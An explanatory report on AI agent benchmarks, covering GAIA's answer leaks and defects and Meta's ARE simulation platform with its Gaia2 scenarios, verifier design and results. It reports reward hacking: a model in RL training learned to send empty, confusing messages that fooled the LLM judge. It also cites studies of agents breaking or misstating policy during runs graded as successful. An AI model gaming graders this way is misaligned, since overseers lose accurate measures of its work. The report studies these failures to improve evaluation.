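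The 83.6% figure is only a rough guide, though, because the agents on Princeton's leaderboard together solved 159 of the 165 questions. Even if all six unsolved questions are defective, agents gave the stored answer to at least 21 of the 27 defective questions. Some pages may have changed after those runs, and some agents may have seen leaked answers. The audit may also be too strict, since it is the work of one developer. anivenu has published the evidence for each decision.

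### What the remedies leave open

The strongest protection against leaks is to withhold the answers, as GAIA does for its test set. An audit in April 2026 showed why this is needed. Researchers in Berkeley scored about 98% on the validation set without solving the tasks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

But developers need the questions to run their agents, so even if the answers are withheld, someone could solve the questions by hand and post the results. Withholding the answers also doesn't help when web pages change, and it makes errors harder to find. anivenu could audit the validation set because its answers are public, but nobody outside the benchmark's team can do the same for the 301 test questions.

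Hugging Face restricts who can submit test results, which makes it harder to find the answers by trial and error. In *Ask for permission to submit eval on test set to GAIA*, zs2331 describes being turned away because the account was not authorised, and asks how much activity an account needs to qualify.

Mialon and colleagues proposed reading the record of an agent's steps as one safeguard, but the leaderboard accepts answers without it. Requiring the record would make copying easier to detect, especially since Han and colleagues found that agents often acknowledge in their reasoning that they have found a dataset with the answers. However, the record would not reveal a memorised answer, and a developer could edit it before submission.

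Another option is to block the websites that host the answers. Han and colleagues recommend this and ask developers to report which sites they blocked. But in their own tests, blocking Hugging Face left most of the benefit of web search in place, and some of that remaining benefit may have come from copies on other sites. Blocking every site with a leak would also remove pages that agents need. For example, arXiv hosts the GAIA paper, which prints several questions with their answers, but it also hosts some of the sources that the questions depend on.

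A date filter is more precise. Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, and scores fell on two of the three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Leaks may explain part of the fall, but the filter also hid newer pages that were legitimate sources. For GAIA, hiding everything published after the benchmark's release in November 2023 would exclude almost every copy of the answers. But the filter would depend on websites giving correct dates, and it couldn't restore the old contents of a page that has since changed.

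Mialon and colleagues suggested renewing GAIA every year by removing broken questions and adding new ones. This hasn't happened, and the only edition on Hugging Face is still the one from 2023. Repairs would not have taken much work. If the whole benchmark has the same share of defects as the validation set, about 76 of the 466 questions need replacing. At two hours each, that is roughly 150 hours of annotators' time, plus the time needed to find the faults.

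Replacing leaked questions is a less practical way to deal with contamination. All 165 validation answers are public, so the team would have to replace the whole set, and the new answers would start to spread as soon as developers could download them. New questions would also make scores from different years hard to compare unless someone reran the older systems, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model.

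A stored copy of the web would keep the pages fixed and the leaked answers out, but it would need to include every page an agent might reasonably visit. Meta avoided that problem in Gaia2 by replacing the web with a simulated phone.

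## Agents Research Environments: how the simulated phone works

ARE loads the same contacts, messages and appointments at the start of every test on Meta's simulated phone, so changes made by an earlier agent don't carry over. The phone has no web browser, so agents won't come across changed pages or leaked answers during a test.

### Why Meta left the live web

A simulation also makes it safe to test write actions, which GAIA leaves out. On the simulated phone, an agent can message the wrong person or cancel the wrong cab without affecting anyone.

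Microsoft researchers give similar reasons in *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026). When an agent practises in a live application, every attempt changes a real account, nobody can reset it between attempts, and the screen hides the true state of the data. The researchers too rebuilt applications around databases they own.

The third reason is that events on a real phone can happen while the assistant is working. A friend may cancel dinner while the assistant is choosing a restaurant. In many earlier tests, nothing changes while the model works out its next step. The paper *ARE* gives two examples, the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench and SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software faults. VendingBench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, simulates the passing of days, but time moves only when the agent acts, and new events arrive together each simulated morning. An agent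 can do well on all of these tests without having to notice an interruption.

The drawback of this control is that a simulation contains only what its makers put into it. Meta's team acknowledges that making simulated environments varied and realistic takes a lot of work.

### The five parts of ARE

ARE's design has five basic concepts:

- An *app* is a set of tools that work on the same data. The Emails app has tools for searching, sending and deleting, and all of them use one mailbox.
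- An *environment* is a collection of apps, their data and the rules that govern them, such as how time passes.
- An *event* is anything that happens in the environment, such as a tool call by the agent, a request from the user or an email from a friend.
- A *notification* is a message that tells the agent about an event.
- A *scenario* is a starting state with scheduled events, usually beginning with a request from the user, and often a way to check the result.

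A developer writes each tool as a short Python function and labels it as a read or write action. ARE turns the function into a description that a model can use. The developer also specifies whether the tool is for the agent, the user or the simulation. For example, only the simulation can deliver a message from a friend, so an agent can't forge the reply it is waiting for.

To send an email, the agent calls a function with a recipient and some text. It never sees a screen, so the test doesn't show whether it could find the right button on a real phone.

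Every environment includes two core apps. One carries messages between the user and the agent, and the other lets the agent check the time or wait.

### How an event gets from the queue to the log

Meta's *Environment API* shows how a scenario's author can schedule an email from a friend to arrive 30 seconds after the start. The author creates an event that specifies the function to run, the email to add and the time, and ARE puts the event in a queue ordered by time.

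ARE's clock normally ticks once a second. At each tick, ARE removes every event that is due from the queue and runs its function, so the friend's email appears in the mailbox after 30 seconds. ARE then logs the completed event with the time, the function's return value and any error. According to Meta's *Source code for are.simulation.environment*, ARE next decides whether to notify the agent, and then checks whether any other events were waiting for this one.

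The agent's own tool calls skip the queue and run immediately, but they go into the same log, so a developer can see in one place what the agent did and what happened around it. Meta's *Events* explains that the designers recorded everything as an event because there are many ways to grade an agent, and a complete log can support all of them, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Some scheduled events depend on things the agent hasn't done yet. If a friend is supposed to reply to the agent's email, the reply has to refer to that email's ID, which doesn't exist until the agent sends it. The scenario's author writes a placeholder for the ID, and ARE fills it in when the reply is due.

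### An event that waits for two others

Events can depend on each other. Suppose a user is organising a dinner, and the scenario contains four events:

1. At 0:00, the user asks the agent to book a table once everyone has replied.
2. Anna accepts 30 seconds after the request.
3. Ben accepts 90 seconds after the request.
4. Carla, who was waiting to hear from both of them, accepts 10 seconds after the later of the two replies.

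When the simulation starts, only the user's request is in the queue. After the request runs, ARE adds Anna's and Ben's replies. Anna's reply runs at 0:30. ARE then checks Carla's event but doesn't add it to the queue, because Ben hasn't replied yet. Ben's reply runs at 1:30. Both replies that Carla's event depends on have now run, so ARE schedules it for 1:40.

The events form a *directed acyclic graph*, with an arrow from each event to the ones that wait for it. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the same event. If Ben were also waiting for Carla, the arrows would form a loop and neither would ever reply.

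An event can also depend on a condition. For example, a scenario might include a driver cancelling a ride, which makes sense only if the agent has booked one. ARE keeps checking for a booking and triggers the cancellation once it finds one. If the check times out before the agent books a ride, the driver never cancels.

### A password that arrives in the wrong app

The *ARE* paper illustrates this with a two-turn scenario. The user first says, "Can you ask my mom to send me our family streaming password?" The agent asks her in Chats, one of the phone's two messaging apps, and tells the user it has done so. The user then asks the agent to forward the password to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for the mother's reply in Chats, but she sends it by email.

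The times in this table are illustrative because the paper doesn't give any. The third column shows the notifications the agent hasn't received yet.

| Clock | What happens | Notification queue afterwards | New in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The user asks for the password | the user's request | user's message |
| 0:04 | The agent finds the mother in Chats | empty | read action |
| 0:09 | The agent asks her for the password | empty | write action |
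| 0:13 | The agent tells the user that it has asked, and the clock stops | empty | write action |
| 0:13 | The user makes the second request, and the clock restarts | the second request | user's message |
| 0:18 | The agent looks for a reply in Chats | empty | read action |
| 0:23 | The mother's email arrives, and the agent searches Chats again | the email | email from the mother, read action |
| 0:28 | The agent opens the email | empty | read action |
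| 0:33 | The agent sends the password to the father | empty | write action |
| 0:37 | The agent tells the user that it has finished | empty | write action |

ARE's verifier checks the first turn while the clock is stopped at 0:13, and the second request comes only if the agent passes. The verifier checks the second turn at the end.

At 0:23 the agent searches Chats even though the password is already in the inbox, because the model chose that search before it was notified of the email. At the start of the agent's next step, the scaffold moves the notification from the queue to the model's input, and the agent changes its plan.

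An agent could easily fail here by ignoring the notification and continuing to search Chats until it runs out of steps. It could also tell the user at 0:23 that there is no reply yet, which sounds reasonable but ends the turn before the father has the password. In a test where the environment doesn't change while the agent works, the email would either have been there from the start or never have arrived.

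### How time passes

In the default setting, one simulated second takes one real second. A developer can make each tick represent a longer period, so that an hour passes in a minute, for instance. (One example in Meta's documentation sets a tick of half a second, which the code would reject because the minimum is one.)

The agent's thinking uses up simulated time. Suppose a user asks the agent to order a cab if no colleague replies within three minutes. An agent that reasons for four minutes before its first action will miss that deadline.

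For Gaia2, ARE pauses the clock during each model call, measures how long the reply takes and then moves the clock forward by that amount. In the password example, the clock stops at 0:18 and jumps to 0:23 once the model answers. The mother's email was due at 0:20, so ARE delivers it when the clock jumps, just before running the search the model requested.

Pausing prevents failed calls from using up simulated time. If a provider's server rejects three requests and accepts the fourth, only the fourth counts toward simulated time. But a slow server still uses up time, because ARE measures the delay from the developer's side. The same model could meet a deadline on fast hardware and miss it on slow hardware, so results on urgent tasks partly depend on how fast the provider runs the model.

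This also limits how repeatable the tests are. *ARE* describes the environment as deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and random seed produce the same events, but the agent is not deterministic. If it takes two seconds longer to reply in one run than in another, it may learn of an email one step earlier or later and act differently, so developers still have to run each scenario several times.

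ARE also has an "instant" mode, in which every action takes one simulated second regardless of how long the model needs to generate it. If a model does much better in this mode, its main problem is slowness rather than poor decisions.

The simulated clock speeds up while the agent waits. An agent with nothing to do until the mother replies can call a tool that waits for the next notification. ARE then jumps from one scheduled event to the next until one triggers a notification or the wait reaches its time limit, so an hour of simulated waiting can take moments. Without this tool, the agent would have to keep checking the inbox, and every check would be another paid model call. Meta's *Foundations* says that ARE can run scenarios spanning weeks or months in minutes.

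The clock stops between turns until the user writes again. On a real phone, messages would keep coming in during the ten minutes a user might take to think of a follow-up.

### What the agent learns without looking

ARE has three notification levels, which work like the settings on a real phone:

| Level | The agent receives notifications of |
|---|---|
| Low | messages from the user |
| Medium | the same, plus emails and chat messages, other people's changes to the calendar, order updates and cancellations, and cancelled or finished cab rides |
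| High | the same, plus new products, discount codes and flats, and other changes to a cab ride |

Gaia2 uses the medium level. At the low level, the agent in the password example would have received no alert about the mother's email and would have had to check the inbox unprompted. If it had called the waiting tool, it would have kept waiting until the time limit, even after the email arrived.

The same model might therefore pass a scenario at one level and fail it at another. Meta's *Notifications* suggests using the levels to study whether agents take more initiative when they receive fewer alerts. More alerts don't always help, because the levels filter events by type, not importance. At the medium level, an unrelated email triggers the same kind of notification as the one with the password.

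The default scaffold is a ReAct loop that checks for notifications only when a new step begins, so it can't interrupt a model while it is thinking. The phone keeps changing while the agent works, but the agent receives notifications of those changes in batches. *ARE* argues that such a loop breaks down when the environment changes continuously, and that future agents should be able to observe and act at the same time. Developers can connect a different scaffold if it can handle ARE's tools and notifications.

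### The Mobile environment

The phone is an environment called Mobile, with 12 apps and 101 tools. The apps include Contacts, Messages, Chats, Emails, Calendar, Shopping, Cabs, Files, an app for flat listings and one that gives the crime rate for a postcode. The model receives descriptions of all the tools at the start of each scenario.

Meta filled several copies of this phone with different people's data and calls each copy a *universe*. One belongs to a retired French physics professor and another to a Chinese professional athlete. Gaia2 uses ten of them.

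A universe contains about 400,000 tokens of plain text on average, or roughly 300,000 words. The labels and formatting that the apps use bring the total to about 800,000 tokens. Neither figure counts the contents of the Files app. Meta tested models that could read at least 128,000 tokens at once, so a model near that minimum couldn't read a whole universe at once and would have to search for what it needed.

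According to Meta's *Universes*, the developers originally thought of a task and then built a phone to suit it. This was slow, and the phones were often too empty to be realistic, so the developers switched to filling the phones first and then browsing them for tasks.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote most of the content. The model is listed as Llama 3.3 in the paper and Llama 3.1 in the online documentation. It started with short descriptions of people from a public collection called PersonaHub and expanded them to fit the universe's location. Froger and colleagues give the example of Helena Mueller, a 43-year-old marketing manager in Berlin. These people became the phone's contacts, and one became its owner.

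The model then wrote conversations and emails between them, using their ages, jobs and personalities. It wrote the calendar one week at a time and summarised each week before starting the next, so that the owner's life would stay consistent over several months. The Shopping app instead has 500 real Amazon products per universe, and the Files app contains public material such as Wikipedia data.

Writing the contacts first prevented some contradictions, because the model could check that anyone it mentioned in an email was also in the contact list. Other contradictions remain. *ARE* lists three problems that the method doesn't handle:

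- The times of messages may not fit the owner's calendar, so the owner might be chatting during a meeting.
- Two people may have a different relationship in their emails than in their chats.
- A message may mention a photo that isn't in the Files app, which has the same contents in every universe.

The annotators worked with the finished phones and checked one another's solutions, so they probably caught most contradictions that would have changed an answer. The remaining ones mainly make the phones less lifelike.

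The text may also be tidier than what people write. The instructions for conversations called for at least ten messages, with the participants taking turns. Real people send several messages in a row, leave questions unanswered and refer to things they said in person. An agent that easily finds a fact in a Mobile conversation might have more trouble on a real phone, though Meta's published experiments don't measure this difference.

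### What Meta released and what it kept

Meta released ARE under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Gaia2 data has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows the same kinds of use if the user gives credit. A company can therefore use either to build a private test.

The release includes a web interface where developers can browse the apps and follow an agent's steps. They can also go back to an earlier step, edit the model's reasoning or tool call, and continue from there. In the password example, a developer whose agent missed the email could change one thought to "check the inbox" and see whether the agent succeeds. This helps developers find the cause of a failure, which they can't do from a GAIA score.

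Meta kept two parts private. The first is the annotation interface, a graphical editor that lets annotators assemble a scenario's events and warns them about mistakes. Meta estimates that it made writing Mobile scenarios about five times faster. Outside developers have to write theirs in Python, so adding to Gaia2 is probably much more work for them than it was for Meta.

Templates can save some of the work of writing scenarios. One template asks how many emails, messages or calendar events the user received from a certain contact in a certain period, and a program fills in the details to produce many scenarios. But *ARE* warns that agents may do well on templates and still struggle with tasks that people write.

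The second part is code execution in the agent's loop. The released agent makes its tool calls one at a time, so it needs at least 30 calls to update 30 contacts. An agent that could write code might do the same job with one short program. *ARE* reports that such agents used resources efficiently in internal experiments, so scores from the standard agent may underestimate what the same models can do. Agents that write code are harder to support because their programs need a sealed-off place to run and a clock that matches the simulated time.

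Developers can also connect real applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. In one demonstration, Hugging Face connected a robot arm, and the agent answered yes-or-no questions by waving it. Connecting a real application removes much of a simulation's protection because ARE can't undo what happens outside the simulation, so Hugging Face advises caution with untrusted tools.

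### Who uses ARE now

The software was at version 1.2.0 in June 2026. Meta distributes it as a Python package that can run Gaia2 or a developer's own scenarios, using models from various companies or models running on the developer's own computers.

Other research teams were still using the platform in late 2026. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tests agents on 128 Gaia2 scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a modified copy of ARE to train and test models. The paper splits Gaia2's 800 public scenarios by universe, with 458 for training, 153 for validation and 189 for testing, so that models are tested on phones they haven't trained on. The separation isn't quite complete if the Files app is still the same in every universe.

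*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) tests on the same two universes, numbers 22 and 25. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because ARE's verifier uses a language model for some of its checks and the papers used different models for this, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini.

### Older benchmarks inside ARE

Meta designed ARE to run other benchmarks too. Froger and colleagues report that they rebuilt five:

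- TAU-bench
- its successor τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools
- the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly
- VendingBench
- GAIA

*ARE* describes how the airline part of TAU-bench became an environment with a single app, in which a language model played the customer. The benchmark's list of correct actions became oracle actions. A conditional event ended the conversation when the agent passed the customer to a human colleague or the customer stopped replying, and TAU-bench's own rules determined whether the agent had succeeded.

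Froger and colleagues conclude that ARE can reproduce existing benchmarks faithfully. The best evidence would be matching scores for the same models on the original and rebuilt versions of a benchmark, but they don't report such a comparison. They also acknowledge that ARE lacks features needed for benchmarks like SWE-bench, which run each task in its own software container.

Rebuilding GAIA in ARE gives it a common log and interface, but the benchmark still has the live web's problems if its agents keep using the live web.

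## How ARE decides whether an agent succeeded

When an agent finishes a scenario, ARE's verifier compares the agent's write actions with the oracle actions, the smallest set of changes that completes the task. The agent passes if every oracle action has a match and fails otherwise.

### The algorithm

1. **Count the tools.** The verifier counts how many times the agent used each write tool and compares the totals with the oracle's. If the oracle solution sends two emails and the agent sent three, the run fails immediately. The only exception in the default settings, according to Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, is that the agent may send the user one extra message.

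2. **Sort the oracle actions.** The verifier arranges them so that each one comes after its *parents*, the events it depends on in the scenario's graph.

3. **Look for a match.** For each oracle action in turn, the verifier looks for an agent action that uses the same tool and doesn't already have a match. If the agent sent two emails, it tries both.

4. **Compare the arguments.** These are the details of the tool call, such as an email's recipient and text. Some need a *hard check*, which is an exact comparison by ordinary code. An agent that replies to an email must reply to the one with the right ID. Free text gets a *soft check*, in which a language model receives the user's task and both versions of the text and decides whether they are equivalent.

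5. **Check the order.** Every parent of the oracle action must already have a match, and the agent must have carried out those matching actions first.

6. **Check the timing.** If the oracle action is due more than a second after its parent, the agent's action must fall within a window around the due time. Froger and colleagues set this window at 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late.

Hard checks allow some harmless differences, such as the order of names in a list of attendees. Soft checks cover meaning, but can also fail an email for an unsuitable tone or a missing signature. A simple pattern search rejects any message that still contains a placeholder like "[Your Name]".

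Annotators give actions that the user wants "immediately" a delay of two seconds, so the timing rule allows the agent up to 27 seconds to perform them. The default window in Meta's documentation opens 10 seconds early, compared with five in the paper, so an action seven seconds early could pass or fail depending on the settings.

In scenarios with several turns, ARE also uses the verifier's matches to run the simulation. If a friend is due to reply to the agent's email, ARE takes that email's ID from the list of matches.

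### Why reading is free

The verifier ignores read actions because an agent can reasonably find the same fact in many ways. Reading still takes simulated time, so an agent that searches too long can miss a deadline, and Gaia2 ends a run after 200 steps. But an agent could open every private message on the phone to find one address and still pass, even though many users would mind this on a real phone.

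### A small example

Suppose the user writes: "Tell Lena on Chats that dinner is at eight, and put it in my calendar. Exactly three minutes after you message her, order me a cab." Leaving out the agent's closing message to the user, there are three oracle actions:

- Send Lena the message in Chats.
- Add the dinner to the calendar.
- Order the cab 180 seconds after the message.

The message and the calendar entry depend only on the user's request, so the agent may do them in either order. The cab order depends on the message, and under the paper's time window, the agent must order the cab between 175 and 205 seconds after messaging Lena.

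| Agent's write actions | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| calendar at 0:10, message at 0:20, cab at 3:25 | pass | the cab comes 185 seconds after the message |
| cab at 0:10, message at 0:20, calendar at 0:30 | fail | the cab comes before its parent, the message |
| message at 0:10, calendar at 0:20, cab at 3:50 | fail | the cab comes 220 seconds after the message, 15 too late |

All three runs pass the count check because each uses the three tools once. In the failed runs, the verifier matches the message and the calendar entry but then finds no valid match for the cab. It reports the unmatched action, so a developer can see where the run went wrong.

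### How often the verifier is right

Meta's team tested the verifier in two ways. First, they edited the oracle solutions, making some changes that should keep a solution valid and others that should make it invalid, and checked that the verifier accepted the valid ones and rejected the rest. This test is quick, but it only catches errors that someone has thought of, and the edited solutions may not resemble what agents do.

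The second test used 450 real runs on Gaia2 scenarios by agents with various models. People labelled each run with the verdict that the verifier should give. For comparison, the team gave a language model all of the agent's actions, the oracle actions and the criteria in one prompt and asked for a verdict. The verifier and this single-prompt judge both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
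|---|---|---|---|
| ARE's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

*Precision* is the share of passed runs that were actually successful, and *recall* is the share of successful runs that were passed. When the language model was the only judge, almost half of the runs it passed were failures.

Dividing recall by precision shows how this affects a benchmark score:

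recall ÷ precision = (correct passes ÷ true successes) ÷ (correct passes ÷ all passes) = all passes ÷ true successes

Dividing a verifier's recall by its precision gives the number of successes it counts for every true success. For ARE's verifier this is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, so it slightly undercounts successes on this sample. For the language model alone it is 0.83 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.57, which would turn a true score of 30% into 47%.

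These ratios apply only to samples with a similar share of true successes. The published figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were true successes. The language model judge passed roughly 220 runs, including about 100 of the 310 failures, while ARE's verifier wrongly passed only one or two. A judge that passes a third of failures and rejects 17% of true successes makes weak and strong agents look more alike than they are. It would give a score of about 33% to an agent that never succeeds and about 73% to one that succeeds 80% of the time.

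Froger and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model having to track every action and dependency at once when it judges alone. In ARE's verifier, ordinary code does the counting and ordering, and the model answers narrow questions about pieces of text. That explanation is plausible, but Llama 3.3 is an old model by late 2026 standards, and a current one judging alone would probably do better than 0.72.

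However, using a more capable model didn't improve ARE's verifier. With either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the soft checks, precision was 0.98 and recall fell to 0.89. The ratio of recall to precision falls to about 0.91, so the same agent would score around 5% lower (38 instead of 40, say) because the verifier used a different model. Recall may have fallen because the team had tuned the prompts for Llama. Meta recommends keeping Llama 3.3 so that results are comparable.

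### One correct set of changes

The verifier treats only one set of write actions as correct for each scenario. In the example, an agent that sends Lena the right words through Messages, the phone's other messaging app, fails at the first step because the tool counts differ. That seems fair when the user has asked for Chats. But if the request had been just "tell Lena that dinner is at eight", the agent would still have failed despite doing what the user wanted.

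The same rule rejects other reasonable solutions. An agent fails if it sends one email to two people when the annotators emailed them separately. It also fails if it moves an appointment by deleting it and creating a new one when the annotators edited the original.

Meta relies on its annotators to prevent such cases. After one annotator writes and solves a scenario, two more solve it without seeing the earlier solutions, and a fourth checks that all three agree. If they don't, the fourth can reject the scenario or make the request more specific. This should catch most requests with two obvious solutions, but three people may choose the same solution out of a habit that an agent doesn't have. The process also tends to make requests more precise than most users would bother to make them, as GAIA's checks did.

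The recall of 0.95 may not account for these wrongly rejected solutions. The labels record the verdict the verifier *should* give, and people who followed its rules would have labelled a message sent through the wrong app as a failure. The 5% of successes that the verifier missed would then come from other errors, such as soft checks that were too strict, and it would reject more than 5% of useful work.

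Tests based on a single solution also can't show whether a verifier rejects other valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines verifiers that AI agents wrote, including 16 that rejected valid solutions because of unjustified checks. Half of these 16 had passed some of the agent's own tests, but those tests used only solutions that the faulty check allowed. A better test uses solutions that differ from the reference. For *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, people prepared 85 alternative solutions to tasks with several valid answers, and the verifiers accepted all of them. Meta partly does this by editing oracle solutions in ways that keep them valid, but the edits can't include a second messaging app if the rules count it as wrong.

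### A model that learned to satisfy the judge

Meta also used the verifier's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In early experiments, the model learned to earn the reward without doing the task.

This happened in search scenarios, where the only write action is the message that gives the user the answer, so the verdict depends almost entirely on one soft check. The model learned to send messages that contained no real answer but confused the language model doing the check into accepting them. These messages became more elaborate as training went on.

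The team added another soft check, the same for every task, that tests whether the agent's message is sensible at all. *ARE* reports that this prevented further cheating in follow-up experiments, but gives no figures.

The episode shows that the precision of 0.99 may not hold for a model trained against the verifier. The 450 runs behind that figure probably came from models that had never been trained this way. During training, a model tries a huge number of variations, and training reinforces any that the verifier accepts, so even a rare error can become common. Someone would need to label a new sample of such a model's runs before trusting its score.

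### Compared with other ways to grade

The dinner request also shows where the grading methods differ. The table is based on three assumptions: the agent tells the user it has finished, the final-answer check looks only at that message, and the end-state check compares the phone's final state with one stored result, ignoring timestamps.

| What the agent does | Final answer | End state | ARE's verifier |
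|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | pass | fail | fail |
| Sends Lena the message twice | pass | fail, if the check counts messages | fail |
| Uses Messages instead of Chats | pass | fail | fail |
| Orders the cab before messaging Lena | pass | pass | fail |
| Adds the dinner on the wrong day, then corrects it | pass | pass | fail |

The third row shows that any check against a single stored state relies on an assumption similar to ARE's, that there is one correct solution. ARE's verifier is stricter only when an agent reaches the same state by a different route, as in the last two rows.

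Checking only the agent's final answer is easy, and it works best when the answer is all that matters, as in GAIA. For tasks that change something, it amounts to trusting the agent's report. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) examines 79,853 failed attempts at business tasks. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one change and ended with a normal closing message, so they could easily have passed for successes. Trusting such a message is a weaker test than GAIA's, which compares the answer with a stored one, but many everyday tasks have no answer to compare.

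An end-state check accepts any route to the right result, including one where the agent makes a mistake and corrects it. This standard is right for many users, since a calendar entry that was wrong for ten seconds does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues also value the method because comparing two databases involves no subjective judgement.

Such checks often miss unwanted changes. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) added one unrequested change to correct solutions from two benchmarks. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps much as ARE does, passed a run that sent the same payment request twice. When WorkArena, which tests agents on office software, ran its verifier once after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. Abrich chose the changes after reading the verifiers' code, so the results don't show how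 common such errors are. But agents do make them. AppWorld's own baseline results include 29 failed runs with a repeated payment request.

ARE's count would reject the repeated payment request. End-state checks can be repaired to do the same. When Abrich added a line to AppWorld's tests that counts the new records, the tests rejected every duplicate and still accepted every correct run. But even a repaired end-state check can miss a mistake made along the way. An agent that briefly cancels the wrong flight may not get the seat back, and if the final booking looks right, only a check on each action will detect the cancellation.

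Froger and colleagues argue that checking actions scales better than checking end states, and that people find a list of actions easier to write and read than a list of differences between two databases. The second claim fits Meta's workflow, where one verifier serves every scenario and annotators only record a solution. Writing a separate checking program for each task is error-prone. *Veritas* (2026) audits 82 such programs from the ALE benchmark and confirms defects in 27. But Meta's published test compared ARE's verifier only with a language model, so it doesn't show that checking actions is more accurate than a good end-state check.

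Neither method reliably detects when an agent breaks a rule without changing the data. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined successful runs on the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench and found that 27% to 78% involved a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. For instance, agents misstated company policy or invented details. When the researchers excluded these runs, no model completed more than 24% of the tasks properly in all four attempts. GPT-5 judged the runs, so some of the reported violations may be wrong. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for τ²-bench. In 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score, the agent broke a procedural rule, such as the requirement to get the customer's confirmation first.

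ARE's verifier would also miss many of these violations. It ignores read actions, so it can't detect whether an agent looked up a rule before applying it. It checks the text of messages, but only against the annotator's version.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, applies to an agent's work. It suits tasks that have no single correct result, such as writing a market report, which ARE's verifier couldn't grade. Rubrics can also give partial credit. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divides computer tasks into subgoals and reports the percentage completed, so an agent that fails at the last step scores higher than one that fails at the first. The verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores the process and the outcome separately, and it can count a run as successful when the agent stops to ask for missing information.

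The weakness of rubrics is that they rely on a judge, which can make mistakes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) finds that a judge that reads only the record of an agent's steps, without opening the files the agent produced, makes most of its errors on criteria about the files themselves. Training with rubrics can also lead to the problem that Meta ran into. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models trained on medical and science rubrics learned to get higher scores from the judge used in training without writing better answers, according to a stronger judge. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

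ARE's soft checks are small rubrics, and Meta's team uses them only for text that code can't compare. *ARE* argues that rubrics work well for tasks that only involve reading but poorly for tasks with many write actions, where models are more likely to exploit them. Meta's own case of cheating is a partial exception, because it happened in search scenarios. Those scenarios were vulnerable because the reward depended almost entirely on the soft check.

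## Gaia2: what it tests and how models did

Human annotators wrote 800 of Gaia2's 1,120 scenarios. Meta adapted the other 320 from 160 of these, either by making the simulated phone less reliable or by putting other agents in charge of its apps. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model passed 42.1%.

### Seven groups of scenarios

Each group contains 160 scenarios:

| Group | Example |
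|---|---|
| Execution | Make every contact aged 24 or under one year older |
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
| Ambiguity | Add an hour of yoga at 6 pm on six days in a row, and ask about any conflicts |
| Adaptability | Arrange to view a flat with a friend, and change the plan if she suggests another flat or time |
| Time | Ask today's colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody answers within three minutes |
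| Noise | The flat viewing again, but with failing tools and irrelevant events |
| Agent2Agent | The question about friends again, but with other agents running Contacts and Chats |

Execution scenarios require a long series of write actions. Search scenarios require many read actions and only one write action, the message that gives the answer. In the example, a friend is anyone who has a one-to-one conversation with the user in Chats, so the agent has to use two apps together.

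Some ambiguity scenarios contain an impossible task, such as buying an out-of-stock item, and others have several valid answers. The agent should complete the clear parts and then report the problem. The request has to include this instruction because users differ in how often they want an assistant to ask. The instruction makes the grading fairer, but it also gives the agent a reason to look for a problem. The scenario ends with the agent's question, so it doesn't test what the agent would do with the reply.

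In adaptability scenarios, the agent does the first part of the task and reports back, and then something happens as a result of its actions. For example, a friend might reply to an invitation. Other events are meant to mislead the agent. In time scenarios, the agent must act at a certain time or in response to an event, either once or repeatedly. In one scenario, it must delete every email that mentions "Black Friday" for the next two minutes.

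In the noise group, the default settings give tools a 10% chance of failing and add ten random events per minute. Meta also changes the descriptions and required inputs of some tools. If each call had an independent 10% chance of failing, an agent making 20 calls would have an 88% chance of at least one failure.

After four annotators had written and cross-checked a scenario, Meta's team looked at how often models passed it. A scenario that models always passed was probably too easy, while one they never passed might be impossible or badly specified. *ARE* reports that this check exposed broken scenarios the annotators had missed.

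The team also used its own agents to calibrate the difficulty, so a score of 42% partly reflects how hard Meta wanted the benchmark to be for the models of 2025. It doesn't mean that a model can do 42% of what people ask of a phone assistant.

### The first results

Froger and colleagues used the same ReAct loop for every model and planned three runs per scenario. These are some of the results, as percentages on a single attempt. "High", "low" and "minimal" refer to GPT-5's reasoning effort.

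| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
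| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
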